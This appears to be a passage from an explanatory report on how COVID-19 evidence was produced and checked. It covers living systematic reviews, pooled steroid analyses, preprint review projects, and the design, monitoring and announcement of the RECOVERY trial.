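Daszak had serious reasons for speaking quickly. He told *Science* (*Scientists 'strongly condemn' rumors and conspiracy theories about origin of coronavirus outbreak*, 2020) that colleagues in China had received threats of violence, and that the choice was to stand up for them or turn a blind eye. The outbreak was then mostly in China, and foreign scientists depended on Chinese data.

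The signatories could have defended their colleagues without giving a verdict on the origin, by condemning the threats, explaining that the genome showed no sign of engineering, and adding that nobody yet knew how the virus had reached people. Doctors did not need to know the origin to treat patients or develop vaccines, so there was little to gain from a verdict in February. It is impossible to know whether the letter helped to preserve cooperation, but China still withheld the data that the advisory group later requested.

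Americans' trust in scientists fell during the pandemic, but it is hard to tell how much the origin statements contributed. Pew Research Center surveys found that the share of Americans with at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists fell from 87% in April 2020 to 73% in late 2023. School closures, masks, vaccine mandates and party politics all contributed, and no survey isolates the effect of the origin statements. *Breaking Trust*, a 2026 review of American officials' messages, lists the promotion of a single explanation among the failures that damaged confidence. But it is a narrative review, so it can't show cause, and it repeats the claim that Fauci gave uncredited editorial input, which he denies.

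The continuing fight is also doing harm. Felicia Goodrum, a virologist at Dartmouth College, told NPR that Senator Paul's focus on the subject aims to sow distrust, and that the tension and funding cuts are already hindering research on preventing the next pandemic. Some of the damage therefore comes from politicians who exploited the overstatement, though the authors' private doubts gave them ample material.

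In experiments that Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues published in 2020, including one on the BBC News website, readers who saw a number with a range around it trusted the number and its source only slightly less than readers who saw the number alone. This suggests that scientists could have admitted uncertainty about COVID-19's origin without losing much trust. The experiments used topics such as unemployment and migration, though, and a frightened public might react differently to a new virus. Still, a statement can set out a majority view alongside the doubts, as some reports on AI risk now do with expert disagreement, which leaves less to retract if the evidence changes.

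## Could rapid reviews keep up with unreviewed papers?

Reporting a majority view and the doubts about it requires reading the studies, and in 2020 few doctors or health officials had the time. Some researchers tried to help by combining the results of all the trials of a treatment and keeping the summary up to date. Others published short expert assessments of single papers, including preprints.

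In a systematic review, researchers search for every study on a question and summarise what they find under rules set beforehand. A rapid review saves time by skipping steps. *Rapid reviews for rapid decision-making during the coronavirus disease (COVID-19) pandemic* describes how a team in Norway did this in 2020. One person, instead of the usual two, decided whether each study was relevant and whether to trust it. The team used no formal checklists and summarised the results in words without averaging them. It could limit its searches to the previous few months because COVID-19 had no older literature. But it felt obliged to include preprints, which varied widely in quality and added a lot of work.

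One reader working alone is faster than two but misses more studies. If each reader overlooks one relevant study in ten, and their mistakes are independent, two readers together overlook only one in a hundred.

### How a living systematic review works

Reviewers usually stop once they finish a systematic review, but in a living systematic review they keep searching and update the summary as new studies appear.

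A living review starts with a search that is repeated regularly. COVID-NMA, a living review run with Cochrane, covered treatments and preventive measures. *Changes in evidence for studies assessing interventions for COVID-19 reported in preprints* (Oikonomidi, Boutron and colleagues, 2020) reports that two people independently searched medRxiv and PubMed, a large index of medical papers, every day. According to *Comparison of effect estimates between preprints and peer-reviewed journal articles*, the team later searched only two databases specialising in COVID-19 studies. Software can do part of this work. Under the plan in *Repurposing existing medications for coronavirus disease 2019*, a program runs daily searches, helps remove duplicates and alerts a reviewer to each new study, while people revise the search terms at least once a quarter.

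Two people then separately decide whether each study belongs in the review and copy out its results, and a third person settles any disagreements. Preprints make this harder because they change. By 15 August 2020 COVID-NMA had found 556 studies, 61% of which had appeared as preprints. Oikonomidi and colleagues compared the versions of the 139 studies that had more than one, and found different results in 42. In 29 of those, an estimate had moved by at least 10% or crossed the threshold for statistical significance. Reviewers who copy a preprint's numbers only once will therefore sometimes average figures that the researchers have since replaced.

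Next, the reviewers rate each trial's risk of bias, meaning the chance that its design or conduct pushed the result in one direction. They ask, for example, whether patients were really assigned at random and whether researchers lost track of many of them. They also rate the certainty of the combined evidence, from very low to high.

The reviewers then pool the results again. With dozens of drugs, they often use a network meta-analysis, which compares drugs that no trial has tested against each other. If drug A and drug B have each been through trials against usual care, the estimated difference between them is

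effect of A versus B = (effect of A versus usual care) − (effect of B versus usual care),

with the effects measured as logarithms of odds ratios. The variances of the two estimates add up, so this indirect comparison is less certain than either of the direct ones.

Repeated pooling also makes false positives more likely. A team that tests a useless drug at the 5% threshold at five evenly spaced points as data accumulate has about a 14% chance of declaring an effect at least once. *Interventions for treatment of COVID-19*, the plan for another living review, the LIVING Project, includes a method that requires stronger evidence while the number of patients is small.

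Finally, the team needs rules for when to update its review and when to stop. The LIVING Project's reviewers were to receive new search results weekly, and a committee would decide each month whether to keep that pace. The *BMJ*, a British medical journal, allowed two years of updates to its living review, *Drug treatments for covid-19* (2020).

The fifth version of the *BMJ* review, *Drug treatments for covid-19*, covers 463 randomised trials with 166,581 patients, up to the start of December 2021. The search for the previous version had ended on 1 March, and in the nine months between the two searches the number of trials more than doubled, with 267 new ones. A doctor who consulted the published review that November would have seen well under half of the trials. The reviewers also left 198 of the 463 trials out of their analyses, because the treatments they tested had too few patients,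 or too few deaths and other outcomes, to support useful conclusions. For patients with severe disease, the review found with at least moderate certainty that three types of drug reduce deaths. Steroids, for example, prevented about 23 deaths per 1,000 patients.

The World Health Organization's living guideline turned such evidence into recommendations. *Therapeutics for COVID-19* reports that its panel, whose members had no conflicts of interest, covered 15 treatments in 14 versions. These came out between 2 September 2020 and 10 November 2023, one every three months on average, and the shortest gap was 27 days. There was no fixed timetable because, as *A living WHO guideline on drugs for covid-19* (Agarwal, Hunt and colleagues, 2023) explains, the panel typically assessed a drug when WHO judged that there was enough evidence.

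### Pooling seven steroid trials

WHO's first recommendations drew on a pooled analysis of steroids, drugs that calm the immune system. The RECOVERY team had announced in June 2020 that one of them, dexamethasone, saves lives. *Could Exogenous Insulin Ameliorate the Metabolic Dysfunction Induced by Glucocorticoids and COVID-19?* reports that several teams testing another steroid, hydrocortisone, then stopped their trials because they thought it would be unethical to withhold dexamethasone. This left their trials too small to show whether hydrocortisone works.

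A group coordinated by WHO combined the trials, following a plan set out in *Corticosteroid therapy for critically ill patients with COVID-19* (Sterne, Diaz and colleagues, 2020). They searched public registries, which list trials before the results are known, so they did not depend on investigators choosing to publish. They then asked each team how many patients in each arm of its trial had died within 28 days.

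Seven trials supplied data on 1,703 critically ill patients. Of the 678 patients on steroids, 222 (33%) died, compared with 425 of the 1,025 (41%) on usual care or placebo. The odds of death (deaths divided by survivors) were 222/456, or 0.49, with steroids and 425/600, or 0.71, without. The odds ratio is therefore 0.49/0.71, or 0.69.

The published figure is 0.66, because the analysts didn't simply add up the patients. They calculated an odds ratio within each trial and averaged the logarithms, giving each trial a weight of one divided by its squared standard error. Working backwards from the published ranges, RECOVERY must have had an odds ratio of about 0.58 and 55% of the weight. The other six trials together had 0.77 and 45%. The average is

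0.55 × ln(0.58) + 0.45 × ln(0.77) ≈ −0.42,

and converting −0.42 back from a logarithm gives 0.66.

| Analysis | Odds ratio for death | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| All seven trials, assuming one common effect | 0.66 | 0.53–0.82 |
| All seven, allowing the true effect to differ between trials | 0.70 | 0.48–1.01 |
| Six trials, without RECOVERY | 0.77 | 0.56–1.07 |

The plan had named the analysis in the first row as the main one. The other two are less reassuring because both ranges just include no benefit. RECOVERY's result was already public when the plan came out in August, so the third row is the closest to an independent check. It also suggests a benefit, but its roughly 700 patients were too few to confirm one on their own.

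The six smaller trials averaged about 116 patients, close to the median size of the early COVID-19 trials. Most of those early trials contributed little, but these six became useful because they measured the same outcome and their investigators shared their results. According to NIHR Bristol Biomedical Research Centre's *Analysis of seven trials finds that corticosteroids reduce risk of death* (2020), the trial teams gave their data to the people writing WHO's guideline before publication. The pooled analysis, three of the trials and the guideline came out on 2 September. The analysts estimated that about 68% of critically ill patients survive with steroids and 60% without, or one extra survivor for every 12 or 13 people treated.

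### Ivermectin and suspect trials

Pooling worked less well for ivermectin. Furuse notes that the drug's apparent benefit depended on retracted and questionable trials. One bad trial can make a useless drug look effective. Suppose five honest trials of such a drug each have 100 patients per group, and ten patients die in every group. Somebody then invents a sixth trial with 300 patients per group, in which three die on the drug and 30 on usual care. The invented trial is the largest, so it has the most influence on the combined result, which is 53 deaths among 800 patients on the drug and 80 among 800 on usual care. Deaths appear to fall by a third, and the difference is statistically significant at the 5% level.

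Careful screening may not catch an invented trial. Two people can independently copy the same false numbers, and a bias rating depends on what the investigators report, so an invented trial can get a good rating if its report describes perfect random assignment. Reviewers can recalculate the average without each trial in turn, which in this example would show that the benefit came from one trial. They can also ask for individual patient records. COVID-NMA's team checked a database of retractions and removed the trials listed there, but this helps only after a trial has been retracted, and the Marseille hydroxychloroquine paper took more than four years to be retracted.

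WHO's panel avoided the mistake by considering the quality of the evidence as well as the average result. It assessed ivermectin because of growing international attention to the drug (WHO, 2021). In March 2021 it recommended using ivermectin only in clinical trials, since the evidence left its effect on deaths very uncertain. Agarwal and colleagues report that later trials reduced the uncertainty, and the panel updated its advice for patients with milder illness in November 2023.

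### Reviewing preprints one at a time

A living review is of little help to a journalist who has to write about a new preprint that afternoon. Preprint review overlays, which publish expert assessments of preprints hosted elsewhere, were meant to fill this gap.

Johns Hopkins University started the Novel Coronavirus Research Compendium in March 2020, and more than 60 academics and students contributed. It reviewed both preprints and peer-reviewed papers. *Curating and translating the evidence about SARS-CoV-2 and COVID-19* (2021), by Redd, Peetluk and colleagues, describes a process in which a program collected new papers every day and eight specialist teams chose those that mattered most to doctors and health officials or were circulating widely. Doctoral students usually drafted a summary of each paper's strengths and weaknesses, and faculty members checked it twice. Most preprint assessments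 also appeared automatically beside the preprint on bioRxiv or medRxiv.

The review of Bendavid and colleagues' antibody survey shows what a review could add. The reviewers rejected the survey's main claim but kept a finding that the data supported, that fewer than 5% of the county's residents had antibodies. A health official could use that finding, because it meant the county was still far from herd immunity.

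However, the compendium could review only a small share of the papers. By 1 January 2021, the teams had screened 54,192 papers, including about 13,000 preprints, and reviewed 527, including 132 preprints, or about 1% in each case. The small share was partly deliberate, because the teams aimed to select the most important papers.

Speed was a bigger problem. The median review came out 30 days after the paper. This was still useful when a journal took months. For preprints that later reached a journal, the review appeared a median of 43 days before the journal version. But the FDA authorised hydroxychloroquine eight days after the journal published the Marseille paper, and the *Lancet* paper on the drug was retracted after 13 days. At the compendium's usual pace, reviews of these papers would have come after the authorisation and the retraction. Redd and colleagues blame the delay partly on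 the time papers took to appear in PubMed and partly on the lack of money for salaries.

Rapid Reviews: COVID-19, a journal from MIT Press, also aimed to review preprints quickly. According to ASAPbio, which keeps a directory of peer review projects, the journal planned to find promising preprints with AI tools, commission expert reviews and publish the reviews openly. Sciety, a website from the publisher eLife, gathers preprint assessments from many such groups. Its *Evaluated articles* list showed 549 articles for Rapid Reviews on 1 December 2025, after more than five years of work. medRxiv alone had 7,882 COVID-19 preprints by the end of October 2020.

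Software can handle far more papers than human reviewers can, but it checks different things. Sciety displays an automated report on Bennett and Steyvers's preprint reanalysing the Santa Clara survey. The programs found shared data and declarations of funding and conflicts of interest, but no limitations section or registered protocol. They found no problems with the bar charts or colours. Checks like these are reasonable, but they don't test whether the statistics are right, so they would not have found the main error in the original survey, an uncertainty range that was too narrow.

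It is hard to tell how much readers used the reviews. By the start of 2021, the Johns Hopkins website had received 112,615 page views from about 42,000 users, and its newsletter had 1,018 subscribers. By comparison, the preprint that claimed a similarity between the virus and HIV drew more than 16,000 tweets. Redd and colleagues could not measure whether the reviews changed what doctors did, because that would have meant interviewing people who were busy with the pandemic. Readers also kept using unreviewed versions of papers after journals had published them. For studies available in both forms, Oikonomidi and colleagues found that a median of 29% of citations went to the preprint.

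### Duplicate reviews and unpaid reviewers

While most preprints went without an expert review, several teams were summarising the same trials. COVID-NMA, the *BMJ* review and the LIVING Project all aimed to search continually for randomised trials of COVID-19 drugs. Some duplication is useful, because a second team may catch the first team's mistakes. But two reviews that both depend on the RECOVERY trial don't independently confirm each other, and reviews can disagree because they include different studies.

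Reviews of steroids for COVID-19 included different studies and reached different conclusions. *Efficacy and safety of systematic corticosteroids among severe COVID-19 patients* pooled seven randomised trials with 6,250 patients, 78% of them from RECOVERY, and found 15% fewer deaths. *Efficacy of COVID-19 Treatments in Intensive Care Unit* left RECOVERY out because critically ill patients were only a subgroup of it, and found no clear survival benefit. *The proportion and effect of corticosteroid therapy in patients with COVID-19 infection*, which included early observational studies, found no effect on deaths. Doctors tend to give steroids to sicker patients, which can hide a real benefit in such studies. By May 2021 there were enough steroid reviews for Cheng, Ma and colleagues (2021) to publish a review of them, *Systemic Corticosteroid Administration in Coronavirus Disease 2019 Outcomes*.

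The people doing this work were often unpaid. The Johns Hopkins compendium published 111 reviews in May 2020 and 41 in December, although about 5,000 new papers appeared in each month. May's total probably included some backlog from before the compendium launched in late April, but Redd and colleagues also describe a team struggling to keep up. In 2021 they wrote that they had found no long-term funding for faculty time.

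Its old reviews are still online in 2026. The *BMJ*'s two-year period for updating its drug review has ended, and the journal published its last version of WHO's guideline in November 2023. WHO has continued the guideline on its own website, where WHO's *Therapeutics and COVID-19* (2025) is dated August 2025, 21 months after the previous version. Rapid Reviews outlasted the emergency by expanding to cover infectious diseases in general, and its list now includes preprints on tuberculosis and polio vaccines. The list grew by only 14 articles between June and December 2025.

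## How did the RECOVERY trial get reliable answers within 100 days?

RECOVERY's investigators announced their steroid result on 16 June 2020, 99 days after they began writing the protocol, the document that sets out what a trial will do. Their trial later contributed more than half the weight in the pooled steroid analysis.

| Date in 2020 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 March | The investigators start drafting the protocol |
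| 13 March | They submit it for ethical and regulatory approval |
| 19 March | The first patient joins |
| 31 March | The data monitoring committee holds its first meeting |
| 8 June | The investigators stop recruiting patients to dexamethasone |
| 16 June | They announce the dexamethasone result |

Peter Horby and Martin Landray of Oxford led the trial. The quick start mattered because patients came in a wave. Sandercock and colleagues report that 151 patients from 30 hospitals had joined by 31 March and more than 400 joined on some days in April. Wilkinson's *BMJ* feature *RECOVERY trial* gives a total of 7,586 patients at 172 sites by 24 April. Recruitment then fell quickly, so a trial that opened in May would have missed the peak.

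The government and the health service also backed the trial. BioPharma Dive reports that RECOVERY was one of three studies given key national trial status, which made it easier for hospitals to decide which trials to join. According to the April 2020 version of the trial's protocol, *Randomised Evaluation of COVID-19 Therapy (RECOVERY)*, a government advisory group on new respiratory viruses had proposed three of the first four treatments: low-dose steroids, hydroxychloroquine and the HIV drug combination lopinavir–ritonavir. The fourth was azithromycin.

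### What the investigators left out

RECOVERY followed the model of ISIS-2, a heart attack trial of the 1980s whose organisers minimised the work of enrolling a patient so that busy hospitals could take part. *Large simple randomized controlled trials* (Buccheri, James and colleagues, 2025), written partly by people who ran RECOVERY, explains how the trial applied this idea.

Anyone in hospital with suspected or confirmed COVID-19 could join, unless the doctor thought the patient's medical history made it too risky. The patient information leaflet had three pages, and hospital staff trained themselves in 20 minutes. If a patient was too ill to consent, a doctor independent of the study could act as legal representative. Staff filled in a one-page online form when the patient joined and another when the patient died, went home or reached day 28, whichever came first.

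The main outcome was death from any cause within 28 days. Many trials pay a panel of experts to decide whether each patient had an outcome such as a heart attack, but deaths don't require a panel. Many also send people to hospitals to compare the trial forms with the medical notes. RECOVERY's team could instead check deaths against national health records, which also covered patients who had moved to another hospital.

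The first protocol was 22 pages long. By July it had grown to 33, still less than a tenth the length of the protocol for the main American trial of the antiviral remdesivir.

The staff collected no laboratory measurements beyond the test for the virus, so the trial could show whether a drug saved lives but not how it affected the virus or the patient's immune system. Richard Haynes, one of the investigators, told BioPharma Dive that the team would not have had its answers by July if it had "added in extra bits".

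The trial was also open label, so patients and doctors knew who was getting which drug, and patients on usual care received no placebo. Belief in a drug can affect how patients say they feel or when a doctor sends them home, but it has much less effect on whether they die. Doctors also sometimes departed from the assigned treatment. In the dexamethasone comparison, 95% of the patients assigned to the drug received a steroid, as did 8% of those assigned to usual care. If the drug worked equally well in everyone, the trial would have measured about 87% of its full effect (95% minus 8%).

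### One control group for four drugs

A computer assigned each patient to usual care alone or to usual care plus one of the drugs. If the hospital had run out of a drug, or the doctor thought the patient definitely needed it or definitely should not have it, the computer chose among the other options. The analysis of that drug left the patient out. Of the 11,303 patients who joined by 8 June, 9,355 were eligible for dexamethasone. The computer assigned 2,104 of them to dexamethasone, 4,321 to usual care alone and the rest to other drugs.

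Testing several drugs against one control group takes far fewer patients than running a separate trial for each. Four separate trials, each with 2,000 patients on a drug and 4,000 on usual care, would need 24,000 patients. With a shared control group, the same four comparisons need 12,000.

Sharing is also the reason for having two control patients for each patient on a given drug. The uncertainty of each comparison depends on 1/n + 1/m, where n is the number of patients on the drug and m the number on usual care. Each control patient helps with all four comparisons and each drug patient with only one, so it pays to have more controls. For k drugs and a fixed total, the uncertainty is smallest when

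m = n × √k,

which for four drugs gives twice as many controls as patients on each drug. Splitting patients equally among the five groups would take about 13,300 people to match the precision of 12,000 split this way.

The comparisons are not independent, however. If the control patients happen to be unusually frail, all four drugs look better than they are.

Each patient could be assigned to only one of the first four drugs, so enrolling patients for one left fewer for the others. This became a problem when the wave receded. The committee had to weigh a slightly more convincing negative result for a famous drug against the chance of finding a benefit by assigning the same patients to another drug.

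From April, the investigators reduced competition between treatments for patients by using a factorial design, in which the computer assigns a patient to one treatment or its control and then, independently, to another treatment or its control. If 6,000 patients join, half get aspirin, and half of each group get colchicine, an anti-inflammatory drug. The aspirin comparison then has 3,000 patients on each side, with colchicine equally common on both, and the colchicine comparison uses the same 6,000 people. Two separate trials of that size would need 12,000. But if aspirin helped only people who were not taking colchicine, the overall comparison would understate its benefit to them, so the analysts would have to examine the combinations too. In the winter of 2020–21, more than 10,000 patients joined each of the aspirin and colchicine comparisons without slowing recruitment to other treatments.

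RECOVERY kept the odds of each assignment fixed, while REMAP-CAP, another platform trial, changed them as results came in (Sirkis, Jones and Bowden, 2022, *Should RECOVERY have used response adaptive randomisation?*). Changing the odds can give more patients the better treatment, but it needs care when death rates change over time. For example, suppose that a useless drug goes to 50 of 100 patients in April, when 30% die, and to 80 of 100 in June, when 20% die. In total, 24% of the patients on the drug die, compared with 27% of the others, so the drug seems to save lives only because more patients took it in June. Fixed odds prevent this problem, and analysts of trials with changing odds can avoid it by comparing patients who joined in the same month.

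### Why 2,000 and 4,000 patients?

When the investigators wrote the protocol, they did not know how many patients would die, so they couldn't calculate how many patients to enroll. They first aimed to enroll as many as possible, then set a number later without seeing results for any of the drugs.

Horby, Lim and colleagues (2021), in the final paper on dexamethasone, explain the calculation. They assumed that 20% of patients would die on usual care and wanted to detect a drug that cut this to 16%. With 2,000 patients on the drug and 4,000 on usual care, the standard error of the difference is

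√(0.16 × 0.84 / 2,000 + 0.20 × 0.80 / 4,000) ≈ 0.0104,

or about 1.04 percentage points. The real difference of 4 points is 3.9 standard errors. The team chose a 1% threshold for significance, which requires 2.6 standard errors, so the result would fall short only if luck pushed it down by 1.3 or more. This happens about one time in ten, so the trial had 90% power. By mid-May the death rate was in fact about 25%. With that rate, the same trial would detect a one-fifth reduction about 97% of the time, compared with 10% for the typical trial of 120 patients.

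The strict threshold also helped protect a trial of several drugs from false alarms. If a trial tests four useless drugs, the chance that at least one seems to have an effect is up to 19% with a 5% threshold for each drug, but at most 4% with a 1% threshold.

The investigators decided how many patients to enroll by looking only at the death rate of all patients combined, so they couldn't tell which group was doing better and their decision didn't bias the result. If they had known that dexamethasone was ahead, they might have stopped enrolling at a moment when luck exaggerated its benefit.

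### A look at the results every two weeks

The data monitoring committee met every two weeks until the end of July 2020, then less often, to check whether any drug was killing patients or clearly saving them. About 48 hours before each meeting, staff who did not know the patients' treatment assignments assembled the data. Two statisticians, who had no vote on the committee, then independently wrote programs to analyse it and compared their results. This guarded against coding errors, and the second statistician could carry on if the first caught COVID-19.

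Frequent checks raise the risk of a false positive, just as repeated pooling does in a living review, so the committee would not consider stopping a drug early for benefit unless deaths had fallen by at least 3 to 3.5 standard errors. The table gives the approximate chance that a drug with no effect crosses each threshold, in either direction, at one or more evenly spaced checks.

| Number of checks | 1.96 standard errors (the usual 5% threshold) | 3 standard errors | 3.5 standard errors |
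|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.3% | 0.05% |
| 5 | 14% | 1% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 19% | 1.4% | 0.3% |
| 20 | 25% | 2% | 0.4% |

Twenty checks at the stricter thresholds are less likely to produce a false positive than one check at the usual threshold. A gap of three standard errors rarely arises by chance, and the risk grows more slowly than the number of checks because each check uses most of the same patients as the one before. Sandercock and colleagues concluded that ten or even twenty checks would hardly affect the overall false-positive rate.

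A strict standard of evidence can delay the news that a drug works. On 28 May the committee had data on 1,998 patients assigned to dexamethasone, and their death rate was 14% lower than on usual care. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in a hundred (2.6 standard errors), which met the usual threshold but not the committee's. The drug also seemed to significantly harm patients who did not need oxygen. The committee wanted follow-up to be complete before anyone outside it saw the results. The investigators still did not know that the drug worked when they closed recruitment on 8 June, and they did so only because they had passed 2,000 patients.

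The committee faced another test that autumn, when RECOVERY was trying an antibody treatment made by Regeneron. On 30 October, Regeneron reported that the monitoring board of its own trial had advised it to stop recruiting hospital patients on high-flow oxygen or ventilators because of a possible safety problem. Six days later, RECOVERY's committee reviewed its own trial's data and recommended continuing. The chairs of the two committees then spoke confidentially, so RECOVERY's committee got more information without any figures becoming public. In the final results, patients who had not yet made their own antibodies benefited from the treatment whatever breathing support they were on.

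### Which patients dexamethasone helped

Doctors disagreed about steroids before the trial. Many guidelines advised against them, yet up to half of patients in some groups received them. Horby and colleagues report the following deaths within 28 days.

| Breathing support on joining | Deaths on dexamethasone | Deaths on usual care | Ratio of death rates, adjusted for age (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
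| Ventilator | 95 of 324 (29.3%) | 283 of 683 (41.4%) | 0.64 (0.51–0.81) |
| Oxygen only | 298 of 1,279 (23.3%) | 682 of 2,604 (26.2%) | 0.82 (0.72–0.94) |
| None | 89 of 501 (17.8%) | 145 of 1,034 (14.0%) | 1.19 (0.92–1.55) |
| All patients | 482 of 2,104 (22.9%) | 1,110 of 4,321 (25.7%) | 0.83 (0.75–0.93) |

After adjustment for age, the drug prevented about one death for every eight patients treated on ventilators and one for every 24 treated on oxygen alone. Patients who needed no breathing support did not benefit, and the drug may have harmed them. The confidence interval for its effect on their death rate ran from an 8% reduction to a 55% increase, so the harm the committee had seen on 28 May was no longer statistically significant.

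Researchers who divide their patients into enough groups will usually find one in which a drug seems to fail. But in this trial the investigators had planned in advance to compare patients by breathing support, and the benefit increased steadily with the severity of the illness. Horby and colleagues suggest that the virus does most of the damage early on, when suppressing the immune system could be dangerous, and that inflammation does more damage later. They could not test this explanation directly because they had not measured the virus or inflammation.

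The adjustment for age deserves scrutiny because it was not in the original analysis plan. The investigators added it when they noticed that, by chance, patients on dexamethasone were on average 1.1 years older than those on usual care. The raw death rates in the bottom row differ by about 2.4 standard errors, whereas the adjusted ratio is about 3.4 standard errors from no effect. Adjusting was reasonable, since age strongly affects the risk of death and the imbalance had made the drug look worse than it was. Even without the adjustment, the difference among patients on ventilators is 3.8 standard errors.

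### The announcement before the paper

The University of Oxford first announced the result in a press statement, *Low-cost dexamethasone reduces death by up to one third in hospitalised patients* (2020), and British hospitals adopted the treatment the same day. The team released a preprint within a week, and the *New England Journal of Medicine* published a preliminary version of the paper on 17 July.

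Critics called this science by press release. Other scientists could not examine the analysis when doctors began acting on it. The hydroxychloroquine result, announced on 5 June, still had neither a preprint nor a paper more than a month later. Haynes and a colleague replied that these drugs were already available and in use, so waiting weeks for peer review would have been unethical when an announcement could improve treatment at once.

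The announced results changed little in the final paper. The ratio went from 0.65 to 0.64 for patients on ventilators and from 0.80 to 0.82 for patients on oxygen. But the NHS's *UK-led clinical trial RECOVERY shows steroid dexamethasone reduces deaths among patients*, a summary of the announced figures, shows why a full paper is useful. For patients on ventilators, it gives a 95% range of 0.48 to 0.88 and a probability of three in 10,000 that luck would produce such a gap. A 95% range that wide would imply a probability of about five in 1,000, while a 99% range would match the stated probability, so somebody probably mislabelled the range. The mistake made the evidence look weaker than it was and would not have harmed patients, but a mistake in another announcement could make the evidence look stronger than it is.

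Knowlson and Torgerson (2020), in *Effects of rapid recruitment and dissemination on Covid-19 mortality*, estimated how many more people would have died if the dexamethasone result had been held back until journal publication. About 6,980 people entered British hospitals with COVID-19 between 16 June and 15 July. If 83% of them could take dexamethasone, as in the trial, and all those on oxygen or ventilators got it, about 1,230 would die, compared with 1,490 without the drug. That is a difference of 260 deaths in a month, or about nine a day. On the same assumptions, waiting only for the preprint would have led to up to about 50 more deaths. This is the fairer comparison, because a preprint would have let other scientists check the work.

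An announcement of trial results is useful only if it includes the size of the effect. In November 2020, REMAP-CAP's investigators announced a 99.75% probability that tocilizumab, an arthritis drug, improved patients' outcomes, but they did not say by how much. RECOVERY's committee, which was monitoring 1,858 patients in its own test of the drug, could make little use of this and recommended that the test continue. RECOVERY's final results, from 4,116 patients, confirmed that tocilizumab reduced deaths and showed that it also helped patients who were already taking dexamethasone.

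### What faster enrolment was worth

At first, RECOVERY enrolled about 15% of Britain's COVID-19 inpatients by the usual estimate, although Horby and colleagues put it nearer 10%. Hospitals enrolled between 3% and 80% of their eligible patients, and nobody has fully explained the difference. Knowlson and Torgerson doubt that workload was the only cause, because recruitment also varied widely between hospitals in trials before the pandemic.

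They calculated that if half of all patients had joined, the trial would have reached its full size by 1 April and announced its results on 9 April. About 77,000 people entered hospital between then and mid-July, and dexamethasone would have saved about 2,880 of them, 2,620 more than the 260 who were saved anyway.

Even that is almost certainly too high. The investigators could announce the real result eight days after closing recruitment because few patients had joined in the final weeks, and only about 5% had yet to reach day 28. On 9 April, patients in the imaginary trial would have been enrolled for only eight to 21 days. Waiting for all of them to reach day 28, and then taking the same eight days, would have delayed the announcement until about 7 May, after the peak. The calculation also assumes high enrolment from the start, but only 30 hospitals had recruited anyone by 31 March. Still,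 on the same assumptions, about 370 more of every 10,000 patients admitted after an earlier announcement would have survived.

Gkekas, Ronaldson and colleagues (2025), in *Improving patient recruitment to randomised trials can be cost-effective*, modelled adding two research nurses at each of the 176 hospital organisations. If each nurse spoke to six patients a day, they would recruit nearly four of them, after allowing for patients who were ineligible or refused. The 352 nurses could enrol 11,303 patients in 8.5 working days. Gkekas and colleagues put the net benefit at about £14 million after paying the nurses. Their use of Knowlson and Torgerson's 9 April date inflates this figure, but they also counted only one year of benefit for each survivor, which lowers it.

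Low enrolment also raises the question of whether the participants were typical patients. Pessoa-Amorim, Goldacre and colleagues (2024), in *Clinical trial results in context*, compared 38,510 English participants with 346,271 people admitted with COVID-19 up to November 2021. People aged 80 or over made up 15% of participants but 28% of all patients, and women made up 37% of participants but 45% of all patients. After adjustment for age and sex, death rates were similar (23.7% for participants and 24.8% for all patients), except in the first wave, when the rate was lower among participants. These differences don't undermine the comparison between the drug and usual care, because patients were assigned at random, but the number of deaths prevented per 100 patients may be different outside the trial.

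Estimates of the lives saved worldwide are much less certain. *Potential health and economic impacts of dexamethasone treatment for patients with COVID-19*, a modelling study, estimated that the drug could save about 12,000 lives in Britain and 650,000 worldwide between July and December 2020. The worldwide range was 240,000 to 1.4 million, and the researchers warned that the true figure could be less than half their estimate if the drug worked differently where oxygen is scarce. Gavi's *The inside story of Recovery* says that the finding may have saved a million lives in nine months. These totals depend on doctors using the drug, and *Clinical trials and their impact on policy during COVID-19*, a review, found that doctors adopted new findings slowly and incompletely.

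### Solidarity

Like RECOVERY, the World Health Organization's Solidarity trial tested several drugs under one protocol and used deaths as a main result. It ran in 405 hospitals in more than 30 countries, and its organisers reported interim results in October 2020, six months after the launch. None of its four drugs helped. Two of them, hydroxychloroquine and lopinavir–ritonavir, had already failed in RECOVERY, so Solidarity independently confirmed those results in a much wider range of hospitals.

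Solidarity was quick by ordinary standards, but RECOVERY had its first results in 11 weeks. Solidarity then paused for seven months before its organisers announced a second phase on 7 May 2021. The BMJ could not establish the reason for the pause. The WHO did not respond to the journal's questions, and other people the journal spoke to blamed bureaucracy and the difficulty of coordination.

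## What had to exist before the emergency?

RECOVERY enrolled its first patient ten days after its investigators began writing the protocol. They could move this quickly because they took their method from a 1980s heart attack trial and relied on nurses, patient records and an approval system that Britain already had.

The heart trial, ISIS-2, randomly assigned 17,187 people with suspected heart attacks to streptokinase (a drug that dissolves blood clots), aspirin, both or neither. This factorial design, which RECOVERY later used to test aspirin and colchicine, let every patient count towards the tests of both drugs, and both saved lives. The organisers thought that success depended mostly on whether doctors and nurses in busy hospitals chose to enter their patients, and that the extra work therefore "must be – and is – absolutely minimal". Landray quotes this passage as a lesson for RECOVERY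 in the slides *Randomised Evaluation of COVID-19 Therapy*. Glasziou and Tikkinen (2021) trace the approach to Richard Peto, who had promoted large, simple trials since the 1970s, in an article for the James Lind Library.

*The Lancet* published ISIS-2 in 1988, so investigators in any country could have copied its design. RECOVERY also relied on institutions that were harder to copy. Britain's National Institute for Health Research (NIHR) ran a network that already had research nurses in hospitals, and it quickly moved them to COVID-19 studies. The network could also tell hospitals which trials to prioritize. A single research ethics committee reviewed RECOVERY for its more than 170 hospitals, whereas in some countries each hospital would have held its own review.

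Patient records were the other advantage. Every National Health Service (NHS) patient has a unique number, and the government collects hospital data centrally to pay for care and track disease. NHS DigiTrials, a service set up in 2019 to supply such records to trials, helped RECOVERY follow its patients. Buccheri and colleagues report that the team linked participants to more than 40 national datasets, which also meant hospital staff did not have to enter details such as ethnicity. Three RECOVERY doctors, writing for Gavi, note that these NHS systems may not have been designed with research in mind.

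### A pneumonia trial with a pandemic mode

REMAP-CAP's investigators had prepared for a pandemic. UCD's *The Pandemic Preparedness that Saved Thousands of Lives in ICU* quotes one of them, Alistair Nichol, as saying they felt they had missed an opportunity during the 2009 influenza pandemic. Pandemics are unpredictable, but people catch severe pneumonia every year. The investigators therefore planned a permanent trial in intensive care units. It would test ordinary pneumonia treatments and could switch to a new infection when one appeared.

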